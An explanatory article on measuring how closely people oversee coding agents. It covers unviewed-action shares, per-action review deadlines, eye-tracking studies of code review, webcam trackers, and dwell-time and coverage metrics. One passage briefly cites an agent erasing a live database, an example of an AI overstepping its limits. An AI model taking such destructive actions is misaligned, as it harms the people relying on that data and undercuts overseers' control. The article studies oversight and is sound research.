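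Now suppose the user reads the history of all 36 missed actions at minute 30, before merging anything. Thirty-three were edits on a separate branch. The other three, no two of them consecutive, were commands that changed a live database.

| Measure | User merges without going back | User reads the history, then merges |
|---|---|---|
| Total time away | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Longest away period | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
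| Unviewed share | 60% | 5% |
| Longest unviewed run | 30 actions | 1 action |
| Buffer at the merge | 0 | 20 |

The clock measures don't change, even though the second user checked much more. The unviewed share falls to 5% rather than zero because the database commands had taken effect before the user saw them. The buffer is still full again, since it measures how up to date the user is, not whether they could still have stopped anything. The unviewed share also depends on how "taking effect" is defined. If an edit took effect as soon as the agent saved the file, the share would stay at 60%.

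### A diff waits for its reader

Long glances away from the road are dangerous because they leave a driver less time to react. A reviewer can still read the same diff an hour later, so measures of agent review need to replace reaction time with a deadline for each action, the latest point at which a reviewer could still prevent or undo a mistake. That deadline may be days away for an edit and immediate for a deletion.

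Many developers also do much of their supervision before or after the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Only real-time monitoring is much like driving. A developer who sets tight limits, corrects the plan and reads every line of the diff could still score badly on time away.

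The driving assumption holds best for actions that don't wait. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit. Even reversible mistakes can become more expensive while nobody is looking, because the agent may build on them. Suppose that each action has the same small chance p of being a mistake, that every later action in the run depends on it, and that the user notices it at the next look. The expected number of wasted later actions in a run of length L is then about

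p × L × (L − 1) / 2

This gives 435p for the run of 30 and 15p for the run of 6, so the longer run wastes 29 times as much work although it is only five times as long. If the user had looked briefly after every ten actions, the total for the 30 would fall to 135p, even though the unviewed share would barely change. One long glance at a phone is more dangerous than several short ones for a similar reason. This is the best argument for measuring the longest run as well as the share, although real actions don't all depend on each other and users don't notice every mistake.

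### Some actions need no watching

An agent that runs tests on a disposable copy of the code can do little harm while its user is at lunch. Most actions in OpenAI's illustrative figures stayed inside the sandbox, so an unweighted share of unviewed actions would mostly describe harmless ones. Weights solve part of the problem:

weighted unviewed share = sum of wᵢ × uᵢ / sum of wᵢ

*A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) examined 57 studies that intermittently blocked the driver's view. In one, drivers who could see nothing on a simulated motorway curve with other traffic avoided crashing for about 7 seconds on average. Drivers evidently have some visual capacity to spare, and the amount varies with speed, lane width, traffic and the individual. The reviewers doubt that any single limit on glance duration suits every situation. Because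 looking away from the road isn't always dangerous, the sandbox is not a strong objection to the analogy between driving and agent use.

Some software already estimates how closely a person should check each action. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the diff, how much of the project it could affect and whether it concerns security. Depending on the score, the agent proceeds silently, adds a line to a summary or stops to ask. In a test with 11 write operations and a simulated cautious developer, it stopped for six operations, including all four that a separate language model had judged to need a check.

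Hedwig's scores would need changes before they could serve as weights. The software asks less often about actions similar to ones the developer has approved, so repeated careless approvals could make a risky action look safe. Weights for measuring review should be based on what an action can damage, regardless of past approvals.

The target for the unviewed share should not be zero. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of survey respondents reported paying less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One practitioner said that following an agent too closely turns its user into a maintainer of AI. If the agent is working in a sandbox and someone will read the result before it leaves the sandbox, looking away may be the right decision.

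### The evidence is in many places

Even in a car, treating "the road" as the only place a driver needs to look is a simplification. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who is about to go straight across a junction and looks right, where a cyclist is riding away. Coders who record only direction would log a glance away from the road, and those who record objects would log a glance at a cyclist who doesn't matter to this driver. Neither record shows that the driver was checking for traffic from the right and still has to check the left. The researchers propose judging drivers by whether they have checked every area their next manoeuvre requires.

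For an agent, each action would likewise need a list of what the user has to see. Take the command `python clear_sessions.py` from the web shop. Suppose that it is action 45 of the 60 and that the user watches it run, but the agent wrote the script at action 25, during the 9-minute gap. The list contains the command, the script and the setting that names the database. A simple extension of the measures is

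coverage of action i = items viewed before eᵢ / items on the list

with an action counting as viewed only when its coverage is 1. If the user has seen only the command, coverage is one third. The unviewed share rises only from 36 to 37 actions out of 60, but the extra one is the action that deletes data.

The list should include absences. It is useful for a driver to see that a side road is empty, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that a user may need to know which sources an agent never investigated, or what it searched for and didn't find. Counts of viewed actions can't cover a search the agent never made, because there is no action to view.

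Status displays are also easy to mistake for evidence that an agent's work is correct. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which of several agents needed attention. The developers completed 63% more tickets in short coding tasks and reported that keeping track took less effort, but their sense of control over the agents did not improve significantly. From a glance at such a dashboard, a developer can learn that an agent has finished but not whether its code is right, so the glance shouldn't count as viewing the review target.

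Writing the lists is the hard part. Ahlström and colleagues note that coders still have to classify glances by purpose by hand, and that no straightforward way exists to decide when a driver has looked enough. The task is easier for agents in one respect. A log of tool calls can show that action 25 created the script that action 45 runs, whereas a car's software often has to infer where the driver intends to go. Software could use that link to require the user to open the script before approving the command. In a simulator test with 16 bus drivers, *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* used a similar check to make sure drivers were attentive before they took back control from the automation. Reasons are much harder to trace than files, though. For example, a log won't show that the user also needed to know about an unwritten refund policy.

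### Looking too briefly

Drivers get into trouble by looking away from the road for too long, while a reviewer is more likely to look at the agent's work too briefly. In an early experiment that Kujala and colleagues describe in their 2016 paper, half-second views of the road seemed to be enough for an experienced driver to keep control between periods without vision, but a reviewer needs much longer than that to read a diff.

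In the 60-action session, the user watched for seven minutes, during which the agent took 24 actions. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of roughly 3,200 words and 12 actions for a single user task. At that rate, the 24 actions would have come with about 6,400 words, which take about 27 minutes to read at an average adult pace of 238 words a minute. Much of the text may not have mattered, but counting all 24 actions as viewed probably overstates how much the user reviewed.

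A maximum time away from the agent's work also needs a minimum time spent reviewing it, which rises with the amount and difficulty of the material. This minimum can rule out only reviews that were too fast to be genuine. Better displays may also shorten genuine reviews. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's actions. Their faster reviews were not always better, because when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

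Drivers also miss things that they look at. *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) tracked the gaze of 13 drivers during 91 left turns at busy junctions. The drivers looked at or very near 72.8% of the relevant road users, but a minute later they recognised pictures of only 36.1%. Gaze did not predict which ones they would recognise. Forgetting surely explains some of the gap, and the researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their recognition task, but measuring gaze was clearly no substitute for testing awareness.

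Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' agent experiment failed in similar ways. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they produced evidence that could have revealed it, for example by running a test with the right input. In five of those 35 tasks, they had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant.

Glance measures can still put a rough upper limit on how much of an agent's work a user reviewed by looking. If a user never viewed an action, that is fairly strong evidence that they didn't review it, unless they checked it some other way, such as with a test. Viewing an action is only weak evidence that they reviewed it.

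### No crashes to set a limit

Crash data provide some support for the 2-second limit on glances, though not much. No comparable dataset for agents links what users viewed to the damage that followed. A fault may also surface months after the approval, when nobody remembers who looked at what.

A record without incidents is also weak evidence of close review. Kujala and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that a driver who avoids a collision has not necessarily looked enough. Similarly, code that never causes an incident may have been correct from the start. Reverted changes, incident reports and planted test items could replace crashes as outcome data. Until someone collects such data on a large scale, a buffer capacity of 20 or a limit of ten unviewed actions is a choice without outcome data to support it.

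Costs could provide a limit without crash data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people monitor a simulated flight with a calculated best strategy, instead of with a fixed rule. For a single agent action, a simple version is that reading is worthwhile if

chance of a mistake × chance of noticing it × cost of the mistake > cost of reading

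Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake, and a careful reader notices half of the mistakes. If a mistake wastes ten hours of work, reading each action is worth up to 18 seconds of the user's time. If it wastes 1,000 hours, reading is worth up to half an hour. This is a good reason to ignore a test run and study a database migration, but organisations rarely know how often agents make mistakes or how often readers notice them.

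People also differ, and Dissanayake and colleagues suspect that no universal threshold will work. For now, it is probably safest to use these measures to compare a user's sessions with their own earlier sessions on similar work. If someone's weighted unviewed share rises from 10% to 50% over a month, the change is worth asking about, even though nobody knows what share is safe.

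## What eye tracking shows about code review

Researchers have tracked programmers' eyes for at least two decades, mostly to learn how people understand code. Some newer experiments study code review, including reviews of code that participants believed an AI had written. These experiments are the best available test of whether researchers can use gaze to distinguish a careful review from a careless one, and so far they can do so only partly. People who look at code for longer don't necessarily find more of its faults, and some look straight at a fault and miss it, much as drivers in Volvo's experiment crashed while looking at the obstacle.

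### How a tracker locates gaze in code

Most research eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye, which makes a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface. When the eye turns, the reflection shifts relative to the centre of the pupil, and software calculates the direction of gaze from that shift. Eyes differ in shape, so each participant first calibrates the tracker by looking at known points on the screen, usually 5, 9 or 13. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy is highest near those points and gets worse during a session, for example when the participant moves or the lighting changes.

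The sampling rate is the number of gaze estimates per second. Webcams provide 30 to 60, while research trackers can provide up to 1,200. Even at 60 a second, a half-hour session produces 108,000 gaze points. Software groups these into fixations by finding points that stay close together for a minimum time or moments when the eye moves below a set speed. Researchers then total the fixations in each area of interest, which may be a whole function, one line, or a single name or symbol.

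Small measurement errors matter a great deal because lines of code are close together. In the web shop example, if the measurements drift slightly downward, a reviewer who looked at the deleted expiry check could be recorded as reading the line below it. Programs that correct drift in ordinary text often assume that people read in order, but people jump around in code. Grabinger and colleagues report that most correction algorithms are less than 70% accurate on code. Even a perfect tracker would leave some doubt about which lines a reviewer read, because the eye sees sharply over an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. On a typical screen that area covers perhaps three lines, so a reviewer may take in a line without looking directly at it.

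Scrolling causes a separate problem, because the tracker only produces screen coordinates, and the code at those coordinates changes. The research toolkit iTrace solves this by recording which part of which file was at each point. Editing is harder to handle, because line 40 may become line 43 while someone is reading it. *gazel* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents software that follows each piece of code through successive versions of a file. In simulations, the editor plugin that feeds it matched coordinates to code with over 99% accuracy at more than 1,000 samples a second. That figure doesn't cover errors in the gaze estimates.

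Pull requests usually appear in a browser. *iTrace-Chrome* (Rohrs, Kozak and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that matches gaze to elements of live web pages, including GitHub's pull request pages, although each type of page needs its own script. Researchers can now track a person's gaze as they move between the code editor and the browser. But iTrace's plugins don't cover a plain terminal, where many users of coding agents see commands and tool outputs.

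### What the two main measures stand for

Total fixation time is the sum of the durations of all n fixations within an area of interest:

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Researchers take a longer total fixation time to mean that the person spent longer processing the code. They also measure saccade length, the distance between one fixation and the next, usually in pixels, and average it over the area. They interpret short saccades as detailed reading and long ones as skimming or skipping, based largely on research on ordinary reading.

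Average saccade length can stay the same when a reviewer rereads code, and this weakness affects the results below. Suppose a reviewer reads a short function with ten fixations of 0.3 seconds each, about 90 pixels apart, and then reads it again in the same way. Total fixation time doubles from 3 to 6 seconds, but the average saccade stays at about 90 pixels, so anyone who judged thoroughness by saccade length alone would conclude that the second reading had added nothing.

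Both measures also depend on the eye-mind assumption, that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. Grabinger and colleagues list this as a limitation of eye tracking, because minds wander. They suggest combining gaze data with other evidence, such as what participants say when asked to think aloud.

### Code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. A screen-mounted eye tracker sampled their gaze 60 times a second.

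People had written all the code. The researchers adapted it from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects and cut the files to about 77 lines each. They chose seven passages of 2 to 25 lines and put a header above some of them. The header named a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a date, a time and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. They also highlighted each header and the passage below it.

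The experiment had a crossover design, so each participant saw labels in two of the four files and none in the other two. Because everyone worked under both conditions, a slow reader would not make one condition look slower. The labelled passages varied between participants, so the researchers could compare identical code with and without the label. They also used eight orders, with four people in each, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either condition.

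Participants spent longer on code with the label. One six-line passage normally took about 15 seconds of fixation time, and the label added about 5 seconds, or 33%. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference on the shortest and simplest passages. Saccade length hardly changed, staying around 85 to 110 pixels.

| Measure | Estimated effect of the label | 95% interval | Approximate change |
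|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 | 39% longer (9% to 75%) |
| Saccade length | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 1% longer (7% shorter to 11% longer) |

The estimates are on a logarithmic scale. The last column converts them to percentages and leaves out the differences between passages.

Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues found in the gaze data that participants spent longer on this code, but found no sign that they scanned it more closely. They concluded that people who believed they were being more thorough were mostly just taking longer. Twenty of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their approach, but they also tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code said they paid it little attention unless they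 had time to spare, but they spent longer on the labelled passages.

The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on what reviewers say about how careful they were. It is weaker evidence that the extra time achieved nothing, because a reviewer who read the labelled code twice would also show more fixation time and unchanged saccades. One developer spent about two minutes on a labelled passage and later went back to another, which sounds like a more thorough review.

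Some of the extra time may also have come from the prompt in the header, which the unlabelled version didn't have. Of the fourteen participants who said they had used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check the code against it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both. Comparing code with its instructions is a sensible way to review it, and people might do the same with a colleague's written specification. The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code.

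The researchers planted faults in all four files, such as wrong variables and missing checks, to make the reviews realistic. They did not score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. We therefore don't know whether the extra 60% of time led people to find more faults. The experiment also had no rubber-stamp approvals for comparison. Everyone was reviewing code in front of an eye tracker, in a quiet room with a researcher present, so the results only compare more careful reviews with less careful ones.

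Gaze also did not show what reviewers were checking for. Twelve participants said they had changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished these twelve from the others. So two people could look at the deleted expiry check for the same length of time, one to check the formatting and the other to see whether expired tokens would now work.

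### Earlier experiments on who wrote the code

Before coding agents existed, Bertram and colleagues tested whether a patch's supposed author affects how people review it. In their 2020 experiment, which Khojah and colleagues summarise, they labelled some patches as machine-generated. Reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a patch was automated. The average saccade was again about 100 pixels, with no significant difference between the two labels. Measuring only time spent on code would have made this shift look like less review, but checking the tests may be a good response to a patch from an unfamiliar program.

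Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 developers code from GitHub Copilot to check and repair, and told only half of them where it came from. Those who knew performed better but had a higher mental workload. They also searched more and switched their gaze more often between the code and its comments. With about 14 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and Copilot in 2024 was much weaker than current agents. Still, the experiment measured performance, and it gives some reason to think that knowing an AI wrote the code can lead people to check it better as well as look at it longer.

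Other labels may affect gaze without affecting the decision. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six Java patches with labels that gave the patch's priority and the author's seniority. The priority label changed how long the students took, and both labels changed how they distributed their attention, but neither significantly changed whether they accepted the patch. Parts of the manuscript describe a different experiment, on help from Copilot, so these results need some caution. If they hold up, a change in gaze does not necessarily mean a change in the quality of the decision.

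### AI suggestions that developers never look at

Code completion tools produce suggestions as the developer types, usually far more than the developer wants. For *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) recorded the gaze and edits of 35 professional and student developers during programming sessions, along with detailed logs of the suggestions. Such studies need these logs because researchers can't say that a developer ignored a suggestion unless they know it was on the screen. The same team has also published *PosEyeDOM*, a logger that records where each Copilot suggestion appears on the screen.

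Developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at each of the others for only about 0.9 seconds and used less than 25% of them. Out of 100 suggestions, a developer would look at about 50, for roughly 45 seconds in total, and use 12 or fewer. The researchers consider this time a minor problem and are more concerned that each suggestion briefly interrupts the developer's work, even if the developer rejects it at once.

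At the average adult reading speed, 0.9 seconds is enough to read about four words. But this average includes the suggestions developers rejected, and a glance is often enough to see that a suggestion is useless, so it doesn't show that developers accept code after reading four words. The half of suggestions that nobody looked at is even less worrying for safety, because a completion that the developer ignores never enters the file. An agent's edit or command can take effect whether or not anyone looks at it, so leaving half of its actions unviewed could be serious if the agent has access to a live database.

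The experiment is more useful as evidence about how much output developers will read. If they skip half of the short suggestions that appear right where they are typing, they are unlikely to read every line that an agent prints in another window. This extrapolates from one kind of tool to another, but it fits the high approval rate that led Anthropic to stop relying on permission prompts.

### Looking at a fault without noticing it

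To test whether gaze measures care, researchers need a task in which some people succeed and others fail. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (2025), Smith, Wallace and colleagues gave 21 programmers real bug reports from three large programs and asked them to find the responsible lines by reading the code, without running it. Most were students, many with industry experience. They had up to 30 minutes for each bug, and the researchers graded their answers from 1 to 5.

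Only about 18% of answers about the bug's location received full marks. A typical participant looked at 23 functions but made 75% of their fixations in five or six of them. Participants who gave poor answers had often looked at the correct line, at least briefly, without recognising it as the source of the problem.

One of the bugs shows how this can happen. In a program called sway, a line frees the record of an input device. That record holds the only pointer to a second block of memory, which the program should have freed first. Once the record is gone, the program can no longer reach the second block, and that memory leaks. A reader can look at the line, see nothing wrong and move on, because the line is a normal instruction and the fault is a missing step before it. A deleted security check is similar, since the remaining code may look sensible.

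The researchers compared attempts with a location score of 4 or 5 to attempts with a score of 1 to 3. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ.

| Average per attempt | Score 1 to 3 | Score 4 or 5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 820 | 888 | 0.39 |
| Duration of a fixation | 437 ms | 432 ms | 0.50 |
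| Different lines read | 183 | 162 | 0.18 |
| Regression rate | 50.7% | 58.6% | 0.003 |
| Distance between fixations | 136.8 pixels | 126.4 pixels | 0.0004 |

The regression rate is the percentage of fixations that fell on a word or symbol the person looked at more than once. Successful participants had higher regression rates and made shorter jumps between fixations, but they did not make significantly more fixations or longer ones. They also tended to spend more time on the faulty line or to return to it. One participant looked at the faulty line about 18 minutes into the task, read other parts of the code, and came back to it before answering.

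These results give some support to treating shorter saccades as a sign of closer reading, since the distance between fixations was about 8% shorter in successful attempts. In Khojah and colleagues' labelling experiment, the interval for saccade length extended to about 7% shorter, so the data only narrowly exclude an improvement as large as the difference between successful and failed attempts on the C programs. This comparison is rough because the tasks and screens were different. Rereading, which would naturally explain the extra time spent on labelled code, was also more common in successful attempts.

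The regression rate would be a poor test of individual reviewers. It ranged from 16% to 78% in the less accurate attempts and from 21% to 79% in the more accurate ones, so a rate of 55% could easily come from either group. Better programmers also contributed more of the successful attempts, so the difference may partly reflect how skilled people read. If so, telling a weaker reviewer to reread more would not necessarily help. Each participant also made several attempts, so the attempts were not fully independent and the p-values are probably too low.

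According to Khojah and colleagues, an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues (2017) found a more direct connection: reviewers who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs. Cause and effect are hard to separate. Looking longer may help a reviewer notice a fault, but a reviewer who has already noticed it will also look longer to work out what is wrong or write a comment. The same doubt applies to the longer task times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

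### Care, confusion and experience

A long look at a piece of code may mean that the reviewer is checking it carefully or that they can't follow it. Yabesi and colleagues treat a longer average fixation as a possible sign of difficulty. *GazeCopilot* (2025), which tested a gaze-based coding assistant with 25 developers, also uses gaze as a sign of how hard someone finds the code. If a company used the same data to rate diligence, its most confused reviewers might get the best scores. Confusion can still be useful in a review if it leads the reviewer to ask a question or refuse to approve. That response might appear in the review comments, but it wouldn't appear in the gaze data.

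A simple time limit is even less reliable because reviewers differ in experience. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bednarik and Tukiainen in which more experienced programmers read more areas of the code than novices did, but in less depth. An expert may recognise a standard pattern at once and spend the time on the one unusual line. Someone who wrote the surrounding code last month may need only a few seconds to review a diff that a new colleague could study for ten minutes and understand less well.

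Some useful reading happens outside the code. In the C study, about 58% of fixations on average fell on code, and most of the rest were on the bug report. For some bugs, the share on code ranged from about 10% to 90% across participants. One of the hardest bugs had relatively few fixations on code because people spent so long on the report. Someone reviewing an agent's work might reasonably spend much of their time on the original request, the test results or the plan, and a gaze score that covers only the diff would miss that reading.

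A more promising measure may be whether a reviewer's reading changes with the material. Studies reviewed by Smith and colleagues found that people's eye movements respond less to a text's content and complexity when their minds wander. A careful reviewer should slow down at a complicated condition and pass quickly over a renamed variable. Khojah and colleagues' participants did roughly this, spending much longer on six lines of nested conditions than on five lines of temperature conversion that followed a familiar pattern. A reviewer who moves through simple and complicated changes at the same pace may not be reading them.

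Nobody has established that gaze data can show when a code reviewer is distracted. Smith and colleagues asked participants every five minutes what they had been thinking about, but participants reported being focused on the task 91% of the time, which left too few distracted moments to compare with the gaze data. Researchers would probably need longer and duller tasks to get enough of them. Approving an agent's routine changes for several hours might work.

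### Predicting the quality of a review

In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* (2023), Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues combined gaze with other signals from the body. They used a desktop eye tracker to record where reviewers looked. They also measured changes in pupil size and in the time between heartbeats, which respond to mental effort, and checked these signals against recordings of brain activity. Their software combined the results with the reviewer's experience, the complexity of the code, the review time and the number of times the reviewer returned to each part. It then predicted how well the person had reviewed the code and pointed out the parts that might need a second look.

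The predictions were 87.77% accurate, give or take 4.65 percentage points. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.85, where 1 would mean the software ranked the reviews perfectly. Madeira's (2022) *iReview*, a set of slides about the team's tool, classifies a part of the code as well reviewed if the reviewer found all of its bugs, and as badly reviewed otherwise. This is a better standard than time spent or self-reported care because it measures what the review is supposed to achieve.

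The accuracy is hard to interpret. The published summaries don't give the number of reviewers, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on new people. The software also used the code's complexity and the reviewer's experience as inputs. Those two alone might predict much of the outcome, since novices miss more bugs in difficult code, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how much the gaze and heart signals added. If reviewers missed bugs in most parts of the code, a program that always predicted a bad review would also seem fairly accurate.

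A predictor with this accuracy would raise many false alarms where careless reviews are uncommon. Suppose that 10 of 100 reviews are careless and that the predictor classifies 88% of both careful and careless reviews correctly. It would flag about 9 of the 10 careless reviews and about 11 of the 90 careful ones, so more than half of the flagged reviews would have been done properly. That may be acceptable if the tool only suggests looking at one function again, as the researchers intended, but its flags would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

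### Webcams outside the laboratory

Few companies will buy a research eye tracker for every developer, but most laptops have a camera. *Investigating the Feasibility of Conducting Webcam-Based Eye-Tracking Studies in Code Comprehension* (Fang, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) recorded 49 people with both a webcam and a research eye tracker as they read code. The webcam captured broader patterns reasonably well, such as how people divided their attention among meaningful structures in the code, but it was poor at identifying which words and symbols they looked at. Another ten people used a webcam outside the laboratory, where the data were noisier and participants had trouble with calibration and with starting the tasks.

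The size of the error explains most of this. For a master's thesis, Kozak (2026) built a webcam tracker that allows for head movement and compared it with a research tracker in a pilot with six people. Its median error was just over 2 degrees under controlled conditions. At 60 centimetres from the screen, that is about 2.1 centimetres, or four half-centimetre lines of code. The two trackers agreed best when the areas of interest were large. Kozak concludes that the webcam is not yet suitable for measuring gaze on single words or symbols, or for measuring fixations and saccades, so it cannot yet provide the main measures used in the laboratory studies above.

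In the web shop example, a webcam with this error could probably show whether the reviewer ever reached the function that checks login tokens, but it could not reliably show whether they looked at the deleted line or one three lines above it. This accuracy may be enough to find large parts of a diff that a reviewer never reached.

GazeAide, the JetBrains research prototype that Albarazi and colleagues describe, is nevertheless meant to track which lines a user looks at. The user looks at nine calibration points, then at five more that the software uses to measure its error, including the vertical error relative to the height of a line. A researcher can therefore see before a session whether line-level data would be meaningful on that computer. During the session, the software smooths the gaze estimates and assigns them to a line only after they have remained stable. It records each line visit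 with its start, its end and the text that was on the screen.

The developers describe visits as estimates of exposure, not as fixations or understanding, and the tool separately stores text that was visible but not visited. Its accuracy was checked at five test points, but is still untested when someone is reading, scrolling and moving their head. If its error were as large as that of Kozak's tracker, the tool would assign many visits to the wrong line.

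GazeAide has features that suit reviewing agents' work. A browser companion can display past Codex conversations and old diffs, so the record extends beyond the code editor. The software saves the text along with each visit, so a researcher can reconstruct what the reviewer had on screen even if the agent has since rewritten the file. The tool can also tint or fade lines the user has viewed. This might help a reviewer notice a section they skipped, but it might also encourage people to sweep their eyes down the page until every line has changed colour. No experiment has yet shown which effect is stronger.

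Using eye tracking in the workplace would raise privacy problems that a one-hour experiment mostly avoids. Grabinger and colleagues note that eye-tracking data can reveal a person's health, tiredness and drug use. GazeAide processes the webcam image on the user's own computer, and its task recordings contain neither the video nor a continuous stream of gaze points. But a history of every line an employee looked at is still sensitive. Software can record how long code stayed on the screen without using a camera, but that doesn't show whether anyone looked at it.

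## Time spent on diffs and the opening of tool outputs

A code review page can record a lot about a reviewer without a camera. It can store which lines of a diff were on the screen at each moment, when the reviewer scrolled, clicked or typed, and whether the window had focus, meaning it was receiving keyboard input. It can also store which files the reviewer opened, which collapsed sections they expanded and whether they reran the tests. Unlike line visits measured by webcam, these records don't estimate where the reviewer was looking, so anyone using them has to infer attention from activity.

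Measuring the time reviewers spend on diffs is older than AI agents. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that SmartBear's code review tool has tracked viewing time since 2006 to find reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size.

### Turning events into time and coverage

Dwell time in this setting is how long the software displayed a piece of material while the user was active. Software can only detect events such as a scroll or a key press, so a simple method adds up the gaps between events and leaves out any gap longer than an idle cut-off, c:

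active time = sum of all gaps between events that last no longer than c

The choice of c can change the result severalfold. For example, a reviewer might open a diff at 9:00, scroll at 9:01 and 9:02, and then study a complicated function without touching the mouse until 9:05. They scroll at 9:05, answer a phone call, scroll again at 9:17 and approve the change at 9:18. They read for six minutes in total.

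| Idle cut-off | Active time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | Leaves out the complicated function |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes | 18 minutes | Counts the phone call as reading |

The five-minute cut-off works here only because the phone call was long and the pause for thought was short. Another reviewer might think about a function for ten minutes, or leave the desk for two. A short cut-off undercounts the time of people who read slowly and keep still, as a difficult change often requires, while a long one counts time when the page was open but nobody was reading it.

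Commercial tools use long cut-offs. Software.com, which sells productivity data to development teams, ends a session after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to its page on *Code Time*. If a developer leaves the editor to look something up and returns within 15 minutes, the whole absence counts, but 20 minutes spent on Slack messages doesn't count at all. The company's stricter measure, *Active Code Time*, has a 10-minute cut-off and counts only editing. Someone who read an agent's code for half an hour without changing anything would have no active code time, so the measure can't be used unchanged for code review.

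Coverage is the share of the diff that the reviewer had on the screen:

coverage = lines displayed for at least m seconds while the user was active / lines in the diff

The minimum, m, excludes lines that flash past when someone drags the scroll bar to the bottom. Coverage is most useful when it is low. For example, if the page collapsed a long file and the reviewer never expanded it, they didn't read that file on that page.

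Large screens inflate both measures. The table below compares two reviewers who each spend four active minutes on a 300-line diff, one on a laptop that shows 30 lines at a time and the other on a tall monitor that shows 100.

| | Laptop, 30 lines | Monitor, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Screens needed for the whole diff | 10 | 3 |
| Display time of each line, if spread evenly | 24 seconds | 80 seconds |
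| Coverage if the reviewer stops after the first screen | 10% | 33% |

The reviewer with the tall monitor appears to spend more than three times as long on each line as the other reviewer, although both spent 240 seconds on 300 lines, or 0.8 seconds a line. Dividing the time among the visible lines removes this difference, but it assigns a closing bracket as much time as a security check next to it. The measurement is less reliable for short diffs because a 90-line diff, for example, fits entirely on the tall monitor, so its coverage reaches 100% within seconds even if the reviewer reads only the title.

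Window focus can undercount or overcount the time a reviewer spends reading a diff. A reviewer with two monitors may read the diff on one while typing a test command on the other, and a reviewer who picks up a phone may leave the diff window in focus without reading it.

Researchers can correct some of these errors in a laboratory. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a plugin recorded how long the code editor was open and active, and how long the participant was reading or typing. The researchers also had a screen recording of each session, and they excluded breaks from the review time. They tested understanding separately, with a questionnaire after the review. For each defect, they also measured the time between the participant opening the pull request and writing a comment that correctly identified the defect. This measure connects time to a result, but someone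 must know in advance where the defects are.

### What Meta and Google measure

Most published figures for review time measure how long a change waited rather than how long anyone spent reading it. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists three meanings of the term in the research literature: review delay, the time from the request to the first feedback; review duration, the time from the request to the conclusion; and review speed, the number of lines reviewed per hour. Delay and duration both include time when the reviewer isn't reading, such as a week on holiday.

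On its engineering blog, Meta (2022) described two measures of code review. Time In Review is how long a diff waits for its reviewers, and Eyeball Time is the total time reviewers spend looking at it. In early 2021, the median Time In Review was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews could take as much as a day, and engineers with slow reviews were less satisfied. Meta wanted to shorten the wait without encouraging people to approve changes without reading them, so it also tracked Eyeball Time, which should fall if rubber-stamping increased.

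Rigby and colleagues, who worked at Meta, describe what appears to be the same measure as time spent on a diff's review page, so despite its name, it probably doesn't involve tracking anyone's eyes. They used it as a guardrail, a measure that an experiment should not make worse. In one experiment, the company randomly divided 82,000 diffs between an old and a new system for suggesting reviewers. Authors clicked on the new system's suggestions more often, and the time reviewers spent on each diff did not change significantly (p = 0.58). In another experiment, with 12,500 authors, software picked an individual reviewer for diffs that would otherwise have gone to a whole team. Those diffs spent 11.6% less time in review, with no sign that reviewers rushed.

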